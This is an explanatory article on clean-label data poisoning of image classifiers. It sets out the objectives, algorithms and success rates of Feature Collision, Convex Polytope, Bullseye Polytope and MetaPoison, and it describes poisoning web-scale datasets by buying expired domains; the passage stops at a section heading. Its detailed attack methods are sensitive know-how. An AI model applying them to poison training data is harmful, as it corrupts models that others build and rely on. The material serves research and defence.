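# Clean-label data poisoning attacks: how they work and why the choice of base sample matters

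## What clean-label poisoning is

In a clean-label poisoning attack, the attacker makes small changes to some of a machine-learning model's training examples but leaves every label correct. A model trained on the altered data gives wrong answers on inputs the attacker has picked and works normally on nearly everything else. The term comes from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), in which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues altered photographs of frogs so that a network trained on them would classify a chosen airplane as a frog. Researchers have since used the same kind of attack on text and malware classifiers, but they still test it mainly on images.

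Every such attack must start from an ordinary frog picture, and some frog pictures make much stronger poisons than others. The possible reasons depend on how a classifier learns and what the attacker is trying to compute.

### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes the pixel values of a picture, outputs a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark in this field, contains 60,000 colour photographs, 50,000 of them for training. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as frog or airplane.

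Training adjusts a model's weights until its scores fit the labels. A loss function measures how poorly they fit, so the loss is small when a frog picture gets a high score for "frog" and large when it does not. Gradient descent works through the training set in small batches. For each batch, it computes which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Every training image therefore has a small influence on the weights, and a poisoning attack works by changing the influence of some images.

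A deep network processes a picture in layers. The list of numbers it computes just before the final scoring layer is the picture's feature vector, and the space of all such vectors is feature space. Pictures with similar content tend to lie close together in this space, even when their pixels have little in common. The final layer divides the space with flat surfaces called decision boundaries, which separate, for example, frogs from airplanes.

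Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of an airplane, the target, as "frog". The target is not in the training set, and the attacker never alters it. Instead, the attacker slightly changes the pixels of some frog pictures, called the bases (so "frog" is the base class). The altered pictures, called the poisons, still show frogs and still carry the label "frog". The victim then trains a network on a dataset that includes the poisons. If the attack works, the region that the network learns to classify as "frog" includes the target. The network's other classifications change little. In an experiment by Shafahi and colleagues with a classifier of dogs and fish, accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%.

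### The attacker's problem

De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, write the attacker's task as two minimisations, one inside the other. Let F(x; θ) be the network's scores for picture x with weights θ, L the loss, t the target, and δᵢ the change made to training picture xᵢ, whose label is yᵢ. Then the attacker must:

> choose the changes δ to minimise L( F(t; θ\*), "frog" ),
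>
> where θ\* minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L( F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ ),
>
> with δᵢ no larger than ε in any pixel if xᵢ is a base, and δᵢ = 0 for all other pictures.

The inner line describes the victim's ordinary training on all N pictures with their correct labels. The outer line describes the attacker's goal, a low loss on the target when it is labeled a frog. The attacker can influence this loss only through the weights that training produces.

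Nobody can solve this problem directly for deep networks. To judge even one candidate set of changes, the attacker has to train a network on it. For older models such as support vector machines, the inner problem has an exact solution, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) recounts that early attacks relied on it. The loss of a deep network, by contrast, has many minima, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the batches. An attacker can instead simulate several steps of gradient descent and differentiate back through them, but this requires keeping every intermediate step in memory. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried this in 2017, crafting one poison at a time against a single-layer network.

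Most practical attacks therefore optimize a proxy that is easier to compute than the real objective and tends to correlate with success. Feature collision, for example, searches for a poison whose feature vector nearly matches the target's.

The formula also doesn't specify how to choose the bases. De Gaspari and colleagues describe the usual procedure as drawing them at random from the base class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of frogs, so an attacker who can alter a few hundred of them has an enormous number of possible sets to choose from, and there is no reason to expect them all to work equally well.

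### A correct label on an altered picture

An attacker who could set labels could add the airplane itself to the training set, labelled "frog", and let the network memorise it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that this is effective, so researchers study targeted poisoning mostly in the clean-label setting, where the attacker can't set labels. That restriction is also realistic wherever somebody else does the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware classifiers, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker modifies, and classes clean-label poisoning as attacks that alter the inputs but not the labels.

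Clean-label poisons resemble adversarial examples, which are also pictures with small, calculated changes. An adversarial example is an altered test input shown to a trained model, whose weights don't change. Clean-label poisoning instead alters training data to change the model and can leave the target input untouched, so it suits attackers who have no access to that input. Shafahi and colleagues imagine a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but it can send its own to people inside the organisation whose mail trains the filter.

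In clean-label poisoning, "clean" describes only the label. The attacker still alters the picture, sometimes visibly. Papers usually treat clean-label as a yes-or-no property and limit the size of the changes as a proxy for it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) instead proposes treating it as a matter of degree, measured by how far the labels in the poisoned data agree with those that people would assign. This definition seems better, because a picture of a frog smeared beyond recognition has no obvious correct label. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that some supposedly clean poisons were plainly distorted.

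Inspecting data by eye is still a weak safeguard. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators reviewed data from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons that had altered content but unchanged labels.

### Attacks with and without a trigger

The airplane example is a triggerless attack, which makes the trained model misclassify one target that the attacker does not modify. A trigger attack, or backdoor, instead trains the model to respond to a pattern called the trigger, such as a small coloured patch. The model then classifies any airplane with the patch as "frog" but still classifies airplanes without it correctly. The attacker has to add the trigger to each input as well as tamper with the training data, but can make the model misclassify any input from the source class, here "airplane".

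Correct labels make backdoors harder to plant. In a mislabelled backdoor, the attacker puts the patch on airplanes and labels them "frog", so only the patch accounts for the label. In the clean-label version, the patch is on real frogs. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) explain in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* that this is harder because the content of the example already fits the label. The network can learn "frog" from the frog and ignore the patch. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in models that handle images and text, still describes them as generally weaker than mislabelled ones, though stealthier.

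One phrase causes constant trouble in this literature. "Target class" means opposite things in different papers, and sometimes both within the study of backdoors.

| Work | What "target class" refers to | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | the true class of the target | airplane |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, on one trigger attack | the class whose pictures the model is to get wrong | airplane |
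| NIST, on backdoors | the label the attacker wants | frog |
| Kirci and Gursoy (written as y_target) | the label the attacker wants | frog |

"Base class" for the frogs and "source class" for the patched airplanes avoid the ambiguity.

### What the attacker may do and know

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on how the victim trains the model. In frozen-extractor training, the victim takes a network someone else has trained and retrains only the final layer, so feature vectors stay where they were when the attacker designed the poisons. Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained network but updates every layer, so the features can shift during training. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so the attacker has to guess what feature space the model will learn. In a paper's title or abstract, "transfer learning" can mean either frozen-extractor training or fine-tuning,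 which makes headline numbers easy to misread.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Shafahi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model and its weights but not the training data, so their attack is grey-box by NIST's definition. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because many victims build on the same few public networks. Attackers without such knowledge design their poisons on a surrogate model and hope the effect carries over to the victim's. These terms are also used loosely. Schwarzschild and colleagues, for example, call a test white-box when the victim uses the same feature extractor the attacker had.

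Experiments also limit how much the attacker may change. The perturbation bound ε caps the change to each pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the common bound of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The poison budget caps the number of altered examples. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark, the attacker may use 25 poisons among 2,500 images with a frozen feature extractor, and 500 among 50,000 when training starts from scratch. Both budgets are 1% of the training set, but the percentage alone is a poor measure. When they kept it at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend across attacks.

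The attack success rate measures how often an attack works. For a triggerless attack, it is the share of attempts in which the target receives the base label. For a backdoor, it is usually the share of triggered test inputs that receive the wanted label. Each triggerless attempt requires a newly trained model, which takes a lot of compute, so samples tend to be small. With 100 attempts and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and many early experiments used 50 attempts or fewer. Small differences between attacks, or between ways of choosing bases, may therefore be due to chance.

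### Getting poisons into a training set

Clean-label poisoning requires the attacker's images to end up in someone's training data. The simplest way is to post them online and wait for a web scraper to collect them, but this depends heavily on luck. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe a method that relies less on luck.

Very large image collections are usually published as lists of web addresses with captions, because the pictures would take up too much storage or raise copyright problems. People who want the dataset download each picture from its original site. Some of those sites' domains expire, and anyone who buys an expired domain decides what later downloaders receive. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71% of the data was on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60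 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. New collections are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M, another large collection, came out, domains costing under $1,000 already held 0.1% of its images. The researchers bought a few domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

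Like a clean-label attacker, someone who buys a domain can change the pictures it serves but not their captions. The attack that Carlini and colleagues simulated, however, was not clean-label. They put the same unrelated picture under 1,000 captions that mentioned a chosen object, such as an apple, and trained a model on the result. The model classified the picture as that object in 60% of cases. A person comparing pictures with captions would have noticed the mismatch. A clean-label attacker would instead put altered pictures of apples under the apple captions, and could choose which apple pictures to alter, because a domain's owner can serve any picture. Dataset maintainers can easily help downloaders detect a swap by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after the researchers warned their maintainers, but three large collections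 published later came without them.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks of this kind by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one in a collection of 3.3 million images, whose new owner was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. In a talk on the same work, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) said that there had been some 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning but almost no real attacks. As of March 2025, NIST listed three real poisoning cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. NIST describes none of them as clean-label, but the VirusTotal case comes close, because attackers submitted variants of real ransomware to a platform that many others rely on.

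Neither the search nor the list documents a clean-label attack on a deployed system. The closest is a demonstration reported by Goldblum and colleagues, in which two research teams used data they had prepared themselves to poison models trained through Google's commercial AutoML service.

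## Poisons that copy or surround the target's features

Feature collision, the attack introduced in *Poison Frogs!*, replaces the attacker's nested problem with one that requires only a single fixed network. The attacker searches for an image that looks like a frog to a person but has almost the same feature vector as the airplane. Two later attacks, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope, surround the target's feature vector with several poisons, so no single poison has to copy it. All three attacks depend on the victim's feature space resembling the attacker's, so they work best against a frozen feature extractor and worst against training from scratch.

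### Copying the target's features

Let f(x) be the feature vector of a picture x, t the target and b the base. Shafahi and colleagues define the poison p as

> the picture x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The term ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² is the squared distance between the candidate and the target in feature space, so a small value puts the poison close to the airplane in that space. The term β‖x − b‖² penalises pixel differences between the candidate and the base, which keeps the poison looking like a frog. The attacker chooses β to balance a closer feature match against less visible change. Both terms can be small at once because tiny, carefully calculated pixel changes can move a deep network's feature vector a long way, a weakness that adversarial examples also exploit.

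The algorithm starts from the base and alternates two steps. The forward step moves the pixels a short way in the direction that brings the features closer to the target's, with λ setting the step size:

> x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

The backward step then pulls the picture part of the way back to the base:

> new x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

The backward step takes a weighted average of the moved picture and the base. If λβ is 0.25 and the forward step moves a pixel from its original value of 100 to 110, the backward step brings it back to (110 + 25) / 1.25 = 108. In their first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two training pictures.

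With a frozen feature extractor f and two classes, the last layer computes a score s(x) = w·f(x) + a, where w is a list of weights and a is a constant. It predicts the base class, frog, if the score is positive. The poison is labeled "frog" but lies among the airplanes in feature space, so the old boundary puts it on the wrong side. Training changes w and a, which turns and shifts the boundary until the poison is on the frog side.

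The target lies almost at the same point in feature space as the poison. Their scores differ by w·(f(t) − f(p)), which can't exceed the length of w times the distance between the two points. So if training moves the boundary past the poison by more than that distance, the boundary must move past the target too. The target isn't in the training set, so training doesn't correct its label. Only airplane images in the training set that lie close to the target can keep the boundary from moving past it.

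Shafahi and colleagues tested this on photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, using the frozen network InceptionV3 as the extractor. The training set held 900 pictures of each class and one poison. They attacked each of 1,099 test pictures, using a new poison and a newly trained last layer each time, and every attack succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. Koh and Liang had reached a 57% success rate on the same task with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. Adding one poison turned the boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. The success rate stayed at 100% when Shafahi and colleagues replaced the pixel penalty with a hard limit of 2/255.

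That perfect score was largely due to the set-up. Each feature vector had 2,048 entries, so the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples. A linear layer with more weights than examples can fit every label, including the poison's, if the feature vectors are linearly independent. Adding cats as a third class kept this advantage for the attacker (6,144 weights against about 2,700 examples), and all 100 attacks succeeded. Shafahi and colleagues warn that attackers can't generally expect such high success rates.

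In a recent test on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues let the attacker know the frozen feature extractor and use 500 poisons. Feature collision succeeded in 15% of trials at a perturbation bound of 8/255 and in 35% at 22/255. The last layer of their network, ResNet-18, has 512 inputs and ten outputs, which gives it 5,120 weights for 50,000 pictures, too few to fit any set of labels. This limit is probably not the whole explanation for the low success rates, because Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials under the same conditions. Each rate rests on only 20 trials, but the gap between the two attacks is far too large to be due to chance.

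### Why one poison fails when every layer trains

Shafahi and colleagues report that any base works when the feature extractor is frozen, but that one base is not enough when the victim trains every layer. They showed this by fine-tuning a small version of AlexNet, an early deep network, that they had already trained on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuning, which they call "end-to-end training", ran for ten more passes with a poison in the data.

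The first experiment used a single poisoned frog image to target one airplane image. Before fine-tuning, the poison and the target overlapped in feature space, as intended. After fine-tuning, the poison was back among the frogs, the target was still among the airplanes, and the final decision boundary had barely moved.

The poison is a frog image whose small pixel changes exploit flaws in the network's early layers. Training on it with the label "frog" produces a gradient for those layers as well as for the last one. Training can therefore fit the label by repairing the flaws, after which the poison's features look like a frog's again and the last layer doesn't need to change. A lone poison thus makes the network more resistant to such pixel changes. Defenders do this deliberately in adversarial training, where they train a model on adversarial examples with correct labels.

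### An overlay and many bases

To get around this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base before optimizing it:

> new b = γt + (1 − γ)b

If the airplane is overlaid on the frog with an opacity γ of 0.3, a pixel that is 200 in the frog and 100 in the airplane becomes 170. The poison now contains some of the airplane's features. The network's early layers can't easily filter these out, because they need the same features to recognise airplanes. The attacker also makes many poisons, each from a different base. For all of them to fail, the network has to learn features that separate every poison from the target while keeping the target with its own class.

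With about 50 poisons, the network often fails to separate the target from them. As training moves the poisons back towards the base class, the target moves with them. The final boundary turns by only fractions of a degree, so the attack works by moving the target across it, whereas with a frozen extractor the boundary itself has to move.

Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of poisons from 1 to 70 and made 30 attempts at each number, drawing targets and bases at random from the test set. Success rose with the number of poisons. With 50 poisons and a 30% overlay, about 60% of bird targets were classified as dogs, and a 20% overlay succeeded less often. For airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53%, and it was higher when they picked unusual airplanes. With 30 attempts, a rate of 60% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the difference between 60% and 53% may be noise.

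The attack has three ingredients: the collision step, the overlay and the variety of bases. In an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisons against an airplane that the clean network recognised with about 70% confidence. The full attack succeeded, and every reduced version failed:

| Version of the attack | Result | What happened or what was missing |
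|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | success | the target moved into the frog region |
| All 50 poisons from one base | failure | the poisons acted as adversarial training on that one picture |
| No collision step | failure | the poisons had the overlay but did not match the target's features |
| No overlay | failure | the poisons shared too little real content with the target |

The failure with a single base is early evidence that the choice of bases matters, but the experiment compared one base with 50, not good bases with bad ones. The appendix illustrates the ablation with a single target, so we can't tell from it how much each ingredient contributes on average. The overlay result has more support, because Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, also found that feature collision fails without the overlay when they compared it with their own attack under the same fine-tuning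 conditions.

The overlay makes the poisons much easier to notice. At 30% opacity, it can change a pixel by up to 76 steps out of 255, more than nine times the common bound of 8. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their poisoned frogs don't look clean. The 60% success rate is therefore not comparable with rates from later attacks that had to stay within a tight bound.

### Surrounding the target

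Feature collision can be extended to attack an unknown network by making each poison match the target in the feature spaces of several surrogate models at once. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) points out two problems with this. First, every entry of the target's feature vector constrains the poison, so each surrogate adds hundreds or thousands of constraints, and the optimizer often satisfies them by making parts of the target visible in the poison image. When the paper used pictures of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, one poison showed the fish's tail and another showed almost the whole fish. Second, even a good match on the surrogates may not carry over to a network with a different feature space.

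Their attack, Convex Polytope, requires only that some weighted average of the poisons' feature vectors match the target's. Write fᵢ for the feature vectors of surrogate i, p₁ to pₖ for the poisons and b₁ to bₖ for their bases. The attacker has to:

> choose the poisons pⱼ and mixing weights cᵢⱼ to minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖ fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ) ‖² / ‖ fᵢ(t) ‖²,
>
> where every cᵢⱼ is at least 0, the mixing weights for each surrogate add up to 1, and no pixel of pⱼ differs from bⱼ by more than ε.

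Averages of this kind are called convex combinations. The convex combinations of two points form the line segment between them, those of three points form a triangle, and those of more points form a solid shape called a convex polytope. The attacker tries to place the poisons so that the target lies inside their polytope. Dividing by ‖fᵢ(t)‖² keeps a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum.

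#### Why a surrounded target takes the base label

The attack works because a linear last layer preserves averages. Suppose the target's feature vector is exactly Σⱼ cⱼ f(pⱼ), with mixing weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Its score is then

> s(t) = w·Σⱼ cⱼ f(pⱼ) + a = Σⱼ cⱼ (w·f(pⱼ) + a) = Σⱼ cⱼ s(pⱼ).

The constant a can move inside the sum because the mixing weights add up to 1. If training gives every poison the base label, all the scores on the right are positive, and so is their weighted average. Three poisons with scores of 0.4, 1.1 and 0.3 and mixing weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give the target a score of

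> 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.20 + 0.22 + 0.09 = 0.51.

This is positive, so the classifier gives the target the base label, even if none of the poisons is close to it. With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to the base class's score minus the score of each other class. If all these differences are positive for every poison, they are also positive for the target.

Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier gives all the poisons the base label but not the target. One such classifier has a flat boundary that crosses the line between the target and the nearest point of the polytope halfway, at right angles. The whole polytope lies on one side of this boundary and the target on the other. An attacker must therefore surround the target to be certain of success against every linear final layer that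 fits the poisons.

This guarantee depends on two conditions that the attacker can't enforce. First, the victim's training has to fit the poisons. If the first poison in the example ended up with a score of −1.5 instead of 0.4, the target's score would be −0.75 + 0.22 + 0.09 = −0.44, and the attack would fail. Second, the target has to be inside the polytope in the victim's feature space, which is unlikely to hold exactly because five poisons span at most four dimensions of a space that has hundreds. Some gap r usually remains between the target and the nearest point of the polytope, which changes the score in the example to 0.51 + w·r.

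An attack can still succeed with a small gap, as long as the total stays positive. If a network tolerates a gap of up to ρ, feature collision succeeds when the target is within ρ of one of the poisons, and Convex Polytope succeeds when it is within ρ of any point in the polytope. That larger region gives Convex Polytope more room for differences between the surrogates and the victim.

#### Crafting the poisons on many surrogates

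The algorithm starts with unaltered bases and equal mixing weights. In each round, it finds the best mixing weights for the current poisons on each surrogate, takes one gradient step on the poisons' pixels, and clips any pixel that has changed by more than ε. Each surrogate has its own mixing weights, so the target can lie in a different part of the polytope in each feature space.

Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogates, training each of six network designs with three different rates of dropout. Dropout is a technique that switches off random neurons at each step. They left it on while crafting the poisons, so each surrogate behaved like a slightly different network in every round. This imitates a much larger collection of models without using more memory.

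Zhu and colleagues tested Convex Polytope on CIFAR-10. They trained the victims' feature extractors on 48,000 pictures, froze them, and retrained the last layer on 500 others, 50 from each class. The attacker made five poisons from pictures of ships to get one particular picture of a frog classified as a ship. The researchers repeated this for 50 frog pictures and eight victim networks. Six victims shared a design with the surrogates but had different weights, and two had designs the attacker had not used. Convex Polytope's success rate was close to or above 50% on most victims, while feature collision on the same surrogates never exceeded 50% on any.

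Several conditions of the test favoured the attacker. The perturbation bound was 0.1 of the pixel range, or about 25/255, three times the common bound. The five bases made up 1% of the 500 training pictures, which is the poison budget Zhu and colleagues report, but 10% of the 50 ship pictures. The surrogates were also trained on the same 48,000 pictures as the victims' extractors. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) reports a later test in which the surrogates and victims had no training pictures in common, and the success rate fell to between 20% and 25%.

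Zhu and colleagues used the first five ships in the fine-tuning set as the bases against every frog. Aghakhani and colleagues kept the same bases to compare the two attacks fairly. Differences in success within these experiments therefore come from the attack, the target or the victim, and the experiments don't measure how much a better set of ships would have helped.

### Putting the target in the centre

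Convex Polytope has a weakness that Aghakhani and colleagues noticed. Its loss reaches zero as soon as the target enters the polytope, so the optimizer has no reason to move the target any deeper. The target tends to end up near the edge, where a slight difference in the victim's feature space can put it outside again. Their attack, Bullseye Polytope, fixes all the mixing weights at 1/k. With m surrogates, the attacker has to:

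> choose the poisons pⱼ to minimise (1/2m) Σᵢ ‖ fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ) ‖² / ‖ fᵢ(t) ‖²,
>
> where no pixel of pⱼ differs from bⱼ by more than ε.

The loss is now smallest when the target sits at the poisons' average, the centre of the polytope. Aghakhani and colleagues correct Zhu and colleagues' description of feature collision with several poisons as the special case of Convex Polytope in which all mixing weights are equal. Suppose, in one dimension, that the target is at 1 and two poisons are at 0 and 2. The poisons' average is 1, so the Bullseye loss is zero, but feature collision would still push both poisons towards 1. Bullseye Polytope lets the poisons miss the target in different directions as long as their errors cancel, which may be why it did so much better than feature collision in Han and colleagues' experiment.

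Centring also keeps the attack from depending too heavily on any one poison. Suppose the victim's network misclassifies the first of three poisons, so that their scores are −0.4, 1.1 and 0.3. With mixing weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the target's score is −0.36 + 0.055 + 0.015 = −0.29, so the attack fails. With equal weights, it is (−0.4 + 1.1 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.33, so the attack succeeds.

Fixing the mixing weights could help for a reason other than centring, such as making the optimization easier. To check, Aghakhani and colleagues ran the attack with nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. They ranked the sets by entropy, a measure of evenness that ranged from 0.67 for the most lopsided set to 2.32 for five equal weights. The weights that Convex Polytope finds had an average entropy of about 1.70. More even sets generally had higher success rates, especially on network designs the attacker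 had not used, which is good evidence that centring itself helps.

They also give a theoretical argument for averaging. Training shuffles the examples, so the trained classifier depends on the set of poisons and not on their order. By a known theorem, any function of a set can be rewritten as a function of the average of some feature map over the set's members. But that feature map need not be the one the surrogates compute. They acknowledge that their argument is not a formal proof, and the experiment with unequal weights is more convincing.

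#### Success rates and running time

Aghakhani and colleagues compared the two attacks on the same frogs, ships and eight victim networks, with frozen extractors and 18 surrogates:

| Setting | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Success with 5 poisons, 800 rounds | 37.25% | 42.5% |
| Success with 10 poisons, 800 rounds | 51.25% | 57.75% |
| Time for 5 poisons, 4,000 rounds | 1,002 minutes | 47 minutes |
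| Time for 10 poisons, 800 rounds | 603 minutes | 7 minutes |

With five poisons, Bullseye Polytope succeeds in 21 more of 400 combinations of target and victim than Convex Polytope, a modest gain. The gain in speed is much larger, because Convex Polytope spends about 15 of its 17 hours searching for mixing weights, a step that Bullseye Polytope skips. An attacker can use some of the saved time to average each poison's features over several random dropout draws. With three draws, Bullseye Polytope took 88 minutes for 4,000 rounds and beat Convex Polytope by an average of 7.4 percentage points over the run.

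Adding poisons raised the attack's success rate more than allowing larger pixel changes did. At 800 rounds, the success rate rose from 28% with three poisons to 57.75% with ten. With five poisons, it rose from 4.5% at a pixel-change bound of 0.01 to 33% at 0.03, which is close to 8/255, and to 40% at 0.05. Beyond that it levelled off, reaching only 43% at 0.3.

Aghakhani and colleagues explain the plateau by examining failed attacks. In most of them, the victim's training set contained real frogs very close to the target in feature space. The classifier has to learn to label those frogs correctly, which keeps the target on the frog side of the boundary and often puts a few poisons there too. Extra poisons can outnumber the nearby frogs, but larger changes to the existing poisons can't move the target away from those frogs.

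A real target may also look different each time a camera captures it. To allow for this, Aghakhani and colleagues replaced the target's feature vector with the average over several photographs of the same object. They tested this on 14 cars photographed from all sides, aiming to have them classified as frogs. With five photographs of the car and still only five poisons, the attack worked on about half of the views they had not used to design it, over 16 percentage points more than with one photograph.

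### When the features shift during training

The convexity argument holds only for a fixed extractor f, and fine-tuning changes f to f′. Even if f(t) was an exact average of the f(pⱼ), f′(t) need not be an average of the f′(pⱼ), because a deep network does not preserve averages of images. Training also pushes the poisons' features towards those of the other ships, but does not force the target's features away from those of the frogs. In the earlier example, a gap r with w·r = −0.7 would lower the target's score from 0.51 to −0.19, even if all three poisons kept their positive scores.

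Zhu and colleagues found that this tends to happen. When the victim fine-tuned every layer, the version of Convex Polytope that uses only last-layer features almost never succeeded. It failed every time on ResNet50, even though that design was among the surrogates, and did best on ResNet18, which was not. They suggest that networks that generalise better can learn to distinguish the poisons from the target, whereas those same networks had been more vulnerable when the feature extractor was frozen.

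Their remedy was to surround the target at several depths of the network at once. If fᵢₗ(x) is the output of surrogate i after its l-th block of layers, the objective that Zhu and colleagues minimise becomes

> Σₗ Σᵢ ‖ fᵢₗ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢₗⱼ fᵢₗ(pⱼ) ‖² / ‖ fᵢₗ(t) ‖²,

with separate mixing weights for each surrogate and depth. Features from earlier blocks separate the classes less cleanly, so the target is easier to pull away from its own class there. Using several depths also has some of the effect of adding more surrogates. With 12 surrogates, success rose above 60% on every victim whose design the attacker had used. GoogLeNet, whose structure differs more from the surrogates', remained very hard to attack.

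Centring the target among the poisons helps more when the feature extractor is also trained than when it is frozen, probably because the target's features move more. Aghakhani and colleagues found that, when both attacks used the multi-layer approach, Bullseye Polytope's average attack success rate was 18 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, or 27 points higher with three dropout draws. The version with three draws took 98 minutes, compared with 1,180 for Convex Polytope. Neither attack transferred to GoogLeNet.

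Networks trained from scratch are harder still to poison. Huang and colleagues made feature-collision poisons from dog images to attack bird images and had no success at any poison budget. But Han and colleagues report that Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 6 of 20 trials against networks trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, and Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a higher rate on that dataset in their benchmark. Networks trained separately on the same data evidently learn feature spaces similar enough for some poisons to transfer between them.

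In their surveys, Zhao and colleagues note that feature collision needs white-box access to the victim's model, and Goldblum and colleagues call this family of attacks brittle when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture and training settings. Feature collision also does poorly against Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer kind of model that handles both images and text. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tests it there as a baseline, with poisons that match features from the model's image encoder, during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The attack succeeded 12.5% of the time on one task and about 2% on two others. On those two tasks, a model trained on clean data gave the attacker's answer up to 1% of the time.

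## Poisons that steer the training gradient

A network trained from scratch develops its feature space during training, so an attacker can't arrange poisons around the target in advance. MetaPoison and gradient matching, both from 2020, instead alter the bases so that the weight changes that reduce the training loss also reduce the attacker's loss, which is the loss on the target when it is labeled as the base class.

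### Looking two training steps ahead

MetaPoison simulates a short stretch of the victim's training. Let θ₀ be the weights of a surrogate, X the training set including the poisons, α the learning rate, and L_train and L_adv the victim's and the attacker's loss. Two steps of gradient descent give

> θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(X; θ₀)
>
> θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(X; θ₁).

The poisons' pixels influence these gradients and therefore the weights θ₂. The attacker can differentiate back through the simulated steps to compute how a small change to each pixel would affect L_adv(θ₂), then move the pixels in the direction that lowers it. The effect over two steps is small, but the victim takes many thousands of steps, and the poisons appear in every pass through the data.

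Earlier attempts on deep networks had unrolled 60 to 200 training steps. Huang and colleagues argue that two steps are enough and may even work better. Most of the useful information is in the first few steps, and numerical errors grow with each additional step. An exact solution would also be tailored to one set of starting weights and one order of batches, neither of which the attacker knows.

Similarly, poisons made on a single surrogate work on that network at that point in its training but fail on freshly initialised ones. MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogates at different stages, the first barely trained and the last trained for over 20 epochs (passes through the data). In each of 60 rounds, the attacker averages L_adv over all the surrogates, updates the pixels, and trains every surrogate for one more epoch. A surrogate that reaches the final epoch starts again from new random weights.

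Huang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, allowing pixel values to change by up to 8/255 plus a limited shift in colour. For each pair of classes, they made poisons against ten targets and trained six networks on each set. With 500 poisons (1% of the data), 40% to 90% of the networks gave the target the base label, depending on network design and the classes. These were the first successful clean-label attacks on deep networks trained from scratch. Success dropped most sharply when the poisoned share of the data fell from 1% to 0.1%, though a single altered dog image occasionally changed the prediction of a ResNet20.

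The attack also beat feature collision at fine-tuning. About 25 poisons were enough for a 100% success rate, without overlaying the target image on them. Training moved the target across the decision boundary even though the poisons didn't lie near the target in feature space, or even among the images of its class, so the attack must work in some way other than collision.

Because MetaPoison minimises whatever loss the attacker chooses, the bases need not come from the class the attacker wants the network to predict. In one test, Huang and colleagues altered images of airplanes to stop the network recognising one particular airplane, and 95% of attempts succeeded with a poisoning budget of 10%. In another, they spread the same budget over all ten classes and induced the label they wanted 40% to 50% of the time.

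The drawback is the amount of computation required. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) put it at the equivalent of nearly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training for one set of poisons, and estimate that an attack on ImageNet would take over 500 days on one graphics processor.

### Why matching gradients works
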